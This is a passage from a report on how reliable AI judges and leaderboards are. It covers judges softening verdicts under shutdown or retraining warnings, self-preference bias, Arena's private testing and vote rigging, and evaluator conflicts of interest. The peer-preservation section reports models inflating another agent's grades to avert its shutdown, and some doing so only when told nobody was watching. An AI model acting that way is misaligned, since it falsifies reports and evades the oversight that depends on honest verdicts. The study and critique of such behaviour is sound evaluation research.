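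On the two safety sets, the judges' verdicts generally shifted most for the subtly harmful answers. The table gives the share of these answers that each judge called unsafe under neutral instructions, then the shift in percentage points under each warning.

| Judge | Test set | Unsafe, neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
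| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | HarmBench | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | WildGuard | 34.9% | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

The largest shift, −9.8, is the drop to 23.3% mentioned earlier. On HarmBench, every judge became more lenient under every warning, but on WildGuard only DeepSeek-V3 did.

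### How much of the leniency holds up

To show that leniency was systematic, Gupta and colleagues divided the HarmBench and WildGuard results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, test set, kind of answer and warning. They report that 58 cells had a shift of zero or below, which would be very unlikely if shifts up and down were equally probable. But this count treats a cell with no change as lenient. Qwen2.5-72B called every refusal safe in all of its runs, so its six refusal cells show no leniency, yet the count includes them. The full results contain 46 cells that fell, 10 that did not change and 16 that rose, so the total at or below zero is 56, not 58.

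The cells also share baselines. DeepSeek-V3 called one of 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe under neutral instructions and none under any of the three warnings, so that single verdict produced three "lenient" cells. Averaging across the warnings gives a fairer count. Of the resulting 24 groups, 17 had a negative average shift, meaning more lenient, five had a positive one and two had none. If nonzero shifts were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this lenient would occur about once in 120 tries, so chance alone is still an unlikely explanation. However, all the evidence comes from HarmBench, where 11 groups became more lenient and none became stricter. On WildGuard, six became more lenient and five became stricter.

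The reported averages are too large as well. Gupta and colleagues give mean shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points for each judge and warning across the two test sets. Averaging the cells in their full results gives −0.3 to −2.6. The overall mean is −1.6, with −2.7 on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard.

They also ran McNemar's test on the five cells they describe as having the largest shifts, and report that all five were significant. But they left out larger shifts in the other direction. For example, DeepSeek-V3 called 55.0% of the MT-Bench refusals unsafe under neutral instructions and 66.3% after the shutdown warning. Choosing the largest shifts from about a hundred cells also makes low p-values easy to find. The usual strict correction divides 0.05 by the number of cells, so each cell would need a p-value below about 0.0005 to count as significant.

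The lowest reported threshold, p < 0.001, is for DeepSeek-V3 on flawed MT-Bench answers, where unsafe verdicts fell from 59 of 80 to 49 of 80. Even if no verdict moved the other way, those ten changes give a p-value of 0.002, or 0.001 if the test counts only changes towards leniency. The peak cell, with a net fall of about 14 verdicts, could meet the strict standard only if almost no verdicts moved the other way. That is doubtful, because Gupta and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 with some randomness in its answers and never repeated the neutral run to see how often its verdicts changed by chance.

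No single cell is therefore strong evidence, but the agreement between cells is stronger evidence. All three judges became more lenient on the subtly harmful HarmBench answers under all three warnings, and Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 did the same on the flawed MT-Bench answers. Developers most need a judge to be firm on borderline answers like these.

It remains unclear whether the consequences caused the softening. The added text began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the evaluation as a safety audit, part of a monitoring programme or a decision about deployment before giving the consequence. No run used a similar preamble without a consequence. The sizes of the shifts also don't seem to fit a judge that weighs outcomes. Gupta and colleagues predicted that permanent shutdown would soften verdicts most, but in their full results the average shift is −1.3 for shutdown, −2.2 for retraining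 and −1.2 for deployment.

All three judges that Gupta and colleagues tested had been available for more than a year when their paper appeared, and none was a leading company's proprietary model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* provides some evidence about newer judges, although it tested other kinds of cue, not consequences. Over twelve tests, the median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, against 8.7 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Judges have not obviously become steadier in general, but newer ones may not lean in the direction or by the amount that Gupta and colleagues measured.

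### Searching the reasoning for the consequences

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the influence of the warnings in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They searched 4,560 chains of thought for words and phrases such as "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users", "consequence" and "I need to be careful", and found none. They conclude that the warnings changed the verdicts without leaving any sign in the reasoning, and that reading the reasoning cannot catch this kind of bias.

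A keyword search can't support such a strong claim. A judge could refer to the warning in words not on the list, and a person or an AI model reading the whole text would notice. The count of exactly zero is also suspicious, because the list includes common words such as "production", "shut down" and "permanently", and many of the answers concern dangerous materials and their effects. Thousands of traces about such answers would probably contain a few of these words by chance, whatever effect the warning had. The search may have run on empty or incomplete text, and Gupta and colleagues don't report testing it on traces known to contain a match. Their results tables also cover only 3,460 of the 4,560 verdicts. On MT-Bench, the tables list between 9 and 13 of DeepSeek-R1's 80 verdicts in each cell, and none for two of the four kinds of answer.

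### Inflating a colleague's score

Other researchers have found models that openly discuss the effect of a grade in their reasoning. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on experiments by Potter, Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, who call this protective behaviour peer preservation. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, worked at a fictional company where each had to assess another AI agent. Honest work would lead to that agent's shutdown, and the instructions did not ask the model to prevent it.

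Two of the scenarios concern grading. In the first, the model summarises a year of financial data and gives the other agent a grade from A to C. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which triggers the shutdown. In the second, the model marks 20 of the other agent's answers against a benchmark, and the researchers chose answers that fall below the pass mark. The honest grade is known in advance in both scenarios, so any inflation is easy to detect.

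Models inflated the grades. Gemini 3 Pro wrote elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and noted in its reasoning that this would lift the other agent above the threshold. Some models graded accurately when told that humans were monitoring them and inflated the scores when told that nobody was. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the task unethical.

The researchers also varied the history between the two agents. A file or a stored memory described their earlier work together and gave a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. All seven models protected even agents with a bad record to some degree, but they protected trusted agents more. In this paired test, the work under review and the consequence of the verdict stayed the same, so the history caused the difference.

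An independent team repeated the experiments later in 2026 with five of the seven models and 50 runs of each combination. In most scenarios, models again did more for trusted colleagues, but the size of the effect was less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also failed to reproduce its own published figures when it reran Gemini 3 Flash on an unchanged set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model behind the service. A paired test of a commercial judge therefore applies to the version available at the time. The replication team used a small AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to extract the grades from the transcripts, and checked only 50 of them by hand.

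The replication also ran a version that kept the history the same but replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. In the four models tested, the behaviour was about as common for the human as for the AI agent. This counts against loyalty between AI systems as the explanation, and it means that a company using AI judges to review its staff should expect similar leniency.

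### Favouring its own answers

A judge can also lean towards answers it wrote, even when its prompt doesn't mention consequences. This matters when a company uses its own model to compare its products with a rival's, or to score the answers used to train its next model. The company gains from the lean even if nobody intended it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how AI judges ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, and removing the written grading criteria didn't reduce it. Judges also seemed to favour other models from the same family, but that calculation included each judge's own answers, so it can't separate a family effect from the judges' bias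 towards their own answers.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern in judges that handle both images and text. All the models it tested favoured their own outputs. When Qwen models judged one another, the judge favoured the other Qwen model in nine of the 12 pairings. Twelve tosses of a fair coin give nine or more heads about 7% of the time, so this is modest evidence of a family preference.

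Simple comparisons can overstate a judge's self-preference because, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out, the judge's own answer may really be better. Researchers therefore look at cases where the judge's own answer is the worse one. Even then, the judge may be guessing when it votes for itself, because a model that got a question wrong often can't recognise the right answer either.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate guessing from bias by swapping the answer. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with a better one from a second model. It then compares a wrong answer to the same question by a third model with the same better one. The self-preference that remains is

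(chance that the judge votes for its own worse answer) − (chance that it votes for the third model's worse answer)

They applied this to four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured. In 44% of the experiments, no bias towards the judge's own answers remained, and the results of about half lost statistical significance. Asking the judges to reason step by step made little difference.

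But some judges still had a real preference. The figures below come from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. Three other AI models decided which answer to each request was better.

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Self-preference left after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
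| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 43.5% | 22.9 |

After the swap, larger Qwen judges show more self-preference than smaller ones, although the raw votes suggest they are less biased. The smallest model chose almost at random, while the largest guessed less. These results cover one model family on one dataset, but they suggest that a better judge is not necessarily more neutral.

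One theory is that judges favour text that seems familiar, as measured by perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a given model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing a judge's own outputs only with others that were about equally familiar to it. Among the most familiar texts, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 for coding and 1.03 for health questions. Familiarity could therefore explain nearly all of the effect on health questions but not on coding. Few of the judges' own outputs were unfamiliar to them, so the comparison gives little evidence about less familiar texts.

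A developer can avoid most of these problems by using a judge from an unrelated family. If that isn't possible, the swap shows whether the judge is favouring its own answers or only guessing.

### Promised rewards

The warnings in the paired test were about consequences for someone other than the judge. Two studies from 2026 instead offered models a reward for good work, which is closer to how a person might bribe a judge.

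In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus. Some prompts offered a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and others said there was no payment. The models were right 68.6% of the time with the bonus and 68.1% without it. Each version covered 3,680 attempts, giving a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, so a large effect would have shown. Telling the models to behave like human participants made no difference either. Half of the tasks were so easy for the models that a bonus could barely raise their scores, but the hard ones left plenty of room for improvement.

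Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes they had already shown they preferred. Seven models first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted about 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. For each task, Zhou and Ackerman paired an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking with one from the bottom third. A panel of three AI judges compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

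| What differed between the two prompts | Wins for the first version | Model-task combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a less preferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| A plea to do well or no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" as the model's role | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, but a simple plea did, so the outcomes' lack of effect can't be explained by judges being unable to tell good work from bad. The plea's effect also casts doubt on Belotti and colleagues' explanation for their own result, that a model always works at full effort and so has nothing to adjust. That may be roughly true of an arithmetic problem with one right answer, but not of an essay.

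Models did produce worse work when winning would fund something that developers usually train models to avoid. Even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, this work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work written with no outcome attached. A consequence can therefore change what a model produces, at least when it involves something the model has learned to avoid. This is more like the reluctance to condemn a colleague than a desire for rewards.

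Neither study asked a model for a verdict or offered anything for a particular one, and the promised money and funding were fictitious. So these null results don't show that a dishonest contestant would fail to sway an AI judge with a promise hidden in its answer. They do suggest that such a promise would work, if at all, because the text is persuasive and not because the payment motivates the judge.

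### Motive, habit or wording

A shift in a paired test shows that something in the added text affected the verdict. To conclude that the judge was trying to influence the consequence, a tester also needs evidence that its verdicts depend on what the consequence means. The judges that Gupta and colleagues tested were not consistently stricter when high scores meant wide release, nor were they most lenient when low scores meant shutdown. A learned reaction to urgent or official wording therefore fits these results better than a motive does.

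Whether AI judges lean towards leniency depends on the message. On four of the five datasets in *Grounded but Not Immune*, claims that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than claims that it had succeeded. Gupta and colleagues also put their warnings in the judge's instructions, where misleading claims sway judges more than they do inside the work under review.

The grading scenarios in the peer-preservation study come closer to showing a motive. Inflating the grades served to avoid a specific consequence, and some models wrote in their reasoning that this was why they did it. Even so, Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way. The possibilities include role-playing, patterns copied from training text, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real drive to preserve other systems. The models treated human employees similarly,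 which fits the overly broad idea of harm better than a drive to protect AI systems in particular.

The wording of a scenario can also make a model appear to have a motive. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research on earlier experiments in which models schemed to prevent their own shutdown. The scheming came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and almost disappeared without that emphasis. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language, which rules out that explanation for peer preservation, but others remain possible.

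Looking inside the model, for example with probes trained to detect collusion, may eventually reveal more about a judge's motive than its verdicts can. Training a judge against a monitor that reads its reasoning is riskier, since the judge may learn to leave the motive out of its reasoning and still slant the verdict.

Whatever the cause of the lean, the first precaution for someone who relies on the verdicts is to make sure the judge's instructions and files don't mention what a score will lead to or which company made the system under review. The developer should then rerun the paired test whenever the judge or its instructions change. A clean result covers only the consequences the tester named. For example, a judge whose verdicts don't change when the warning is about shutdown may still lean when a document in its files mentions that a colleague would lose their job over a low score.

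## Checking a public ranking for private trials, organised votes and bets

A tester can have an AI judge grade the same answer twice under different instructions, but cannot do that with the people who vote in a public ranking. So anyone who relies on a ranking has to look at how the operator collects votes, which scores it publishes and who gains from the result.

The best-known ranking of AI models comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model.

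### From votes to a score

Arena names the two models only after the visitor votes, and according to its *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the ranking. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes that do count, so beating a strong model raises a model's score more than beating a weak one, and scores can be compared even between two models that were never paired.

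The scores use a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model that leads by 100 points is expected to win 64% of the time, and one that leads by 10 points 51.4% of the time. The gaps at the top are small. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the top three on 24 November 2026 as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,539 points, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523. Carbon would be expected to beat Neon about 52 times in 100.

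Random error can be larger than that. When two models are evenly matched, each vote is like a coin toss, so the share of wins after n votes has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, one percentage point of wins corresponds to about seven points of score. The standard error of the score is therefore about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes, 6 after 3,000 and 3.5 after 10,000. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and usually waits for more.

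### Who votes and who pays

Anyone can vote, and Arena doesn't pay voters. Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round* put the audience in early 2026 at more than five million monthly users from 150 countries. These users choose to take part and ask their own questions, so the scores measure what this particular group likes.

Their votes also reflect habits unrelated to quality. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-to-one chats on its site into comparisons between two models, and it has counted those votes since May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term to its formula for each bias to keep it out of the scores.

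Arena earns its money from companies that develop or use AI models. It launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025. LMArena said the service was bringing in money at a rate of $30 million a year by December, and The Next Web reported a rate of $100 million by June 2026. Roof and Drew, in The Information, named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. All four make models that Arena ranks. Customers get detailed results and, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, samples of the feedback behind them.

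Arena mentions the relationship in its FAQ, but the public does not know how much each ranked company pays. Arena doesn't cast the votes, but it decides how often each model appears, how many unreleased models a developer can test and which votes to discard. A commercial interest could affect any of these decisions. Nobody has shown that a customer bought a higher ranking, and Arena says it treats all developers alike.

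### Twenty-seven trials and one published score

Before releasing a model, a developer can ask Arena to test it under a code name. Arena reports the score privately, and the developer can withdraw the model at any point. The ranking includes only models that the public can use. LMArena has defended this rule by saying that people can then try the ranked models themselves and verify the results.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers used this arrangement in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about two million comparisons involving 243 models, and counted each developer's unnamed models using further comparisons collected from the site between January and March 2025. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and one of them then entered the public ranking in second place, according to the paper's conference version. Google had tested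 10, and The Decoder gives Amazon's total as 7. Meta had tested another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Testing many variants raises the published score even if none is better than the rest. Suppose all 27 are equally good, with a true score of 1,400, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to about 1,200 votes. About two-thirds of the measured scores will lie between 1,390 and 1,410. But the developer publishes the highest, which averages about 1,420. In general, the expected excess over the true score is the standard error times m, the average maximum of as many draws from a standard bell curve as there are variants.

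| Variants tested | m | Excess with 1,200 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |

An excess of 20 points is larger than the gap between first and third place in November 2026. In the example, every voter is honest and the excess comes entirely from luck.

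Real variants differ in quality, so some of the advantage is genuine. If the true scores of the 27 variants also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest measured score will be about 28 points above the average. Half of that lead is luck, which fades as more people vote, and the rest is a real difference in quality that remains.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a small model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. A 17-point gap is ordinary because each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, but a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

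The study's simulation of larger numbers of trials is also a weak spot. In the main text, testing 20 variants adds about 50 points, but a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points for testing 10. Even a 50-point gain requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than random error alone would produce after a few thousand votes.

Eight of the thirteen critics had a stake in the ranking because they worked for Cohere, whose models compete in it. They disclosed this. The researchers started the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than its rivals.

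### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena replied that the simulated gains came from an arbitrarily chosen spread and were unrelated to its own data. It estimates that a developer who tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. The table above gives 14 points for the same case, so both sides accept that the bias exists but differ on its size.

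New votes gradually remove the bias. If Arena pools votes from before and after the release, an excess of 20 points from 1,200 early votes falls to 7.5 after 2,000 new votes and to about 2 after 10,800. The bias is therefore largest on launch day, when the developer is most likely to advertise its score.

Arena also argued that private testing helps developers find the model people like best, and that this is good for everyone. This is partly right, but the model that pleases Arena's voters may not be the one customers get. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to appeal to human preferences. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's complaint that Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder reported that the version Meta released to the public did much worse when Arena later ranked it.

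In response to the charge of favouritism, Arena said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It added that Cohere had itself tested nine models before release in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Willison thought that Arena had skipped the most interesting point in the study. If developers can quietly withdraw their weaker scores, the ranking rewards them for many attempts, and the public learns less about how often they fail.

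The dispute also concerned data. Developers learn from the conversations their models have on Arena, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of them. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that an AI judge had scored this test, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. Arena also put the share of comparisons involving open models at 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. Most of the difference arises because the study's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding models whose weights anyone can download brings its total to 38.6%.

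Singh and colleagues asked for five reforms, and Arena has adopted some of them.

| Reform | Arena's published rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score and end withdrawals | Developers receive private results and can withdraw a model |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers can test several, within Arena's capacity, and there is no stated cap |
| Retire the same share of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
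| Show voters the models whose scores are least certain | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| Name every retired model | A public list, since 15 June 2025 |

The list of retired models appears in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, and the other rules are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena's sampling rules have changed during 2026. In April, its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still listed extra exposure for new and leading models as an example of the adjustments it might make, but the later version omits this. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to pairings that appear often, so a model's popularity on the site should not distort the scores.

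Two other changes address the Llama 4 problem and the selection effect directly. A developer that wants a score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the model tested is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. Arena's original promise in 2025 would have required 2,000 new votes, but only for developers that had tested more than 10 variants at once. The current rule covers more models but doesn't say how many votes are enough.

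### Organised votes

Private trials distort a ranking even when every vote is honest, and dishonest votes can distort it too. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues used an offline copy of the ranking without defences to estimate that roughly a thousand votes would be enough to promote a chosen model or demote a rival. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because the researchers could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. Arena's founders helped to write the paper.

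A small number of dishonest votes can change a model's score. If a model has won half of 10,000 honest comparisons, 300 dishonest wins raise its score by about 10 points, and 1,000 raise it by about 32. Chance alone would be very unlikely to change the score that much, since the standard error at 10,000 votes is 3.5 points. Dishonest votes change the score more when a model has fewer honest votes.

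The effort needed to rig votes also depends on how often the model appears. A second study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, reports that any given model appeared in only about 1% of new comparisons, because Arena had more than 190 models. At that rate, a person would need to go through about 100,000 comparisons to cast a thousand votes on one model. But Singh and colleagues found days on which a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of comparisons, which would cut the number to about 3,000. Showing all models equally often therefore makes the ranking harder to manipulate as well as fairer.

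When Huang and colleagues began working with Arena's developers, Arena already had bot protection, detection of malicious users and limits on how fast anyone could vote. They proposed other defences, including a login and reCAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs), which Arena was adding when the paper appeared. By their analysis, the defences substantially raise the cost of manipulation.

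Arena has since tightened its filters. In July 2025, it strengthened two of them. One limits how often the same popular question can count, and removes around 10% of votes. The other drops conversations in which a visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity, and affects less than 4%. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It did not report how many votes this removes, and the filter will probably also discard votes from some honest people with unusual tastes. In January 2026, Arena reported that applying its filters more consistently had barely changed the rankings.

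Nobody outside the company has measured how many votes it would take to manipulate the ranking with all of these defences in place. The estimate of a thousand votes is for an undefended copy, and the figure for the live site is presumably much higher.

### Bets that depend on the ranking

Until recently, developers had the most to gain from false votes. Prediction markets now let anyone profit from them by betting on the ranking. On Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest, people buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract priced at 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%.

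Polymarket and Kalshi both offer monthly contracts on the best AI model and settle them using Arena's text ranking, without its correction for the style of answers. Polymarket's contracts name a company, while Kalshi's name a particular model. For the December 2026 contracts, Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. New York time on December 31 and Polymarket checks it at noon. DeFi Rate collected the trading volumes for 2026.

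| Month | Winner on Polymarket | Polymarket volume ($ million) | Kalshi volume ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| February | Anthropic | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| March | Anthropic | 16.2 | 0.6 |
| April | Anthropic | 21.1 | 1.4 |
| May | Anthropic | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| June | Anthropic | 22.3 | 0.1 |
| July | Anthropic | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| August | Anthropic | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| September | Anthropic | 4.2 | 0.3 |
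| October | Google | 4.2 | 0.1 |

The volumes for these ten months total about $143 million on Polymarket and $10 million on Kalshi. Much less than that was at risk, because a contract that changes hands ten times is counted ten times, and Kalshi counts each contract at its full $1 value even if the buyer paid three cents. *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025) describes research which found that wash trading, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts, had significantly inflated Polymarket's figures.

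A single bettor could still have a strong motive to vote dishonestly. Someone who pays $4,000 for 20,000 contracts at 20 cents each will receive $20,000 if the chosen company finishes first. If dishonest votes raised its chance from 20% to 50%, they would be worth $6,000 to the bettor on average. In the inequality for shading a verdict, b is that $6,000 and the penalty F is close to nothing, since an Arena voter who is caught loses only an account that earned no money. The bettor doesn't need to work for an AI company, and the false votes only have to stay in the count until the ranking is used to settle the market.

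Something similar may have happened with music. Castle, a company that sells protection against bots, reports that the song "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd suddenly reached first place on Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026. Traders on Kalshi had given Todd about a 2.5% chance of a number-one song that month. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already settled the bet. No public evidence links the streams to a bettor, or to Todd and his team.

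Bets also give people who never vote a financial interest in the ranking. Polymarket has offered contracts on whether the next model in a series would enter Arena's ranking above a given score, according to Struct, a website that tracks Polymarket trades. A developer's staff may have seen that model's private results, which would let them bet on a score they already know.

In 2025, somebody claimed on an online forum to have manipulated Arena's ranking and profited from bets on it. People who replied put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000 and mentioned two markets. The poster had apparently used a script to vote. Arena answered that its defences would stop a simple script, that it might have discarded the votes without the poster noticing, and that it would release a test showing that this kind of attack fails. Some readers pointed out that Arena had not said it had found and blocked these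 particular votes. They also said that the forum's moderators had removed the post at Arena's request, which made the claim harder to examine.

Nobody has confirmed the manipulation or the profit, and there is no publicly proven case of anyone rigging Arena's ranking to win a bet. This would be hard to prove from outside. Polymarket's trades are visible under pseudonyms, but an investigator would have to match them with records of who voted for what, which only Arena holds.

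### What to ask of any ranking

The first things to check are the number of variants the developer tested privately and the number of votes each received, which are enough to estimate the luck in a new score. If the developer publishes the best score of ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, luck adds about 17 points on average (1.54 standard errors of 11 points each). A simpler remedy is a second score that uses only votes cast after the release. The developer could not have used those votes to choose its model, so this score needs no correction for that choice.

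The withdrawn scores are also worth asking for. If the published score is the highest of twenty close together, the model probably owes its place to luck, but if it is far above the others, the model is probably better at pleasing these voters. The reader needs to know, too, whether the ranked model is the one customers can buy.

An operator that filters votes should publish how many it discards for each model and the ranking before and after filtering. If filtering changes the leader, readers also need to know how often the filter discards honest votes. Without those figures, it is safer to treat models within 10 or 20 points of each other as tied.

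As with an outside evaluator, the reader should ask which ranked companies pay the operator, how much they pay, and whether paying gets them more private tests, more appearances or more data. The operator should also say whether its staff, and anyone who sees private scores, may bet on the ranking.

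## Checking who pays an outside evaluator and what else it could gain

An outside evaluator may be the only organisation that has tested an unreleased model and can publish the results. Most readers can't repeat the tests, so they have to judge the report partly by what the evaluator stood to gain. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper about the context of AI evaluations, notes that researchers have long understood why conflicts of interest should be disclosed, and that auditors' independence is still a concern in AI.

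### Ties to ask about

An evaluator's most obvious tie to the company it evaluates is its fee. If the fee is fixed before the work starts and payable whatever the evaluator finds, a favourable verdict earns it nothing extra, but it may still hope for the next contract. A reader should therefore ask how much the company pays, what share of the evaluator's income that is, and whether the company can withhold it. The same questions apply to Arena, which sells to companies that it ranks.

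An evaluator that refuses fees needs other funding, usually donations. If a donor owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company, a report that raises the share price by 0.1% makes those shares worth $1 million more. The donor can influence the report without asking for anything, because staff can guess which findings would make next year's grant harder to get. The evaluator may not know what its donors own.

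Besides money, companies often give evaluators free use of their models, which they usually sell by the token, a small unit of text. A reader can count the free tokens as income at the public price. Access to unreleased models, internal records and staff is harder to value because only the company can provide it. An evaluator that takes no fee may depend on that access more than a commercial auditor depends on any one client.

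An evaluator's past and possible future jobs both matter. A former employee may still hold shares, have friends at the company, or have promised not to criticise it. Beth Barnes, who founded the nonprofit evaluator METR, used to work at OpenAI. She wrote in an online discussion that she had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She also said that she had signed a release with a non-disparagement clause when she left, and had later received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable.

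A future job can be worth far more than a fee. Suppose an AI company would pay an evaluator's employee $300,000 a year more than they earn now, and the employee expects to stay for two years. If a favourable report raises their chance of an offer by five percentage points, their expected gain is 0.05 × $600,000 = $30,000. A check of the evaluator's accounts would miss this incentive, because the organisation itself may gain nothing.

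An evaluator who owns shares in the company under review gains from a favourable report, and one who owns shares in a rival may gain from a harsh one. A critical report therefore doesn't prove that its author was independent.

The hope of being invited back is the hardest tie to see because it can exist without a contract or a conversation. Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance each year of having its access renewed. Each renewal then brings ten years of access on average, counting the year just renewed. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 70%, and later chances return to 90%, the evaluator loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 years of access on average. If a year of access is worth 100 to the evaluator, the benefit b in the inequality for shading a verdict is 200. A term of several years that the company cannot cut short would remove most of this pressure until the term is nearly over.

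### FrontierMath and the funder with the answers

FrontierMath is the best-known case in which the public learned late of an evaluator's financial tie. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, announced this mathematics benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its several hundred new problems, and Epoch kept nearly all of them private so that models couldn't learn the answers from the web. The leading models of the time solved fewer than 2%.

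On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Around the same time, Epoch, the institute that built the benchmark, added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting its creation. For about six weeks before that, readers had assumed that Epoch had no stake in any company's score.

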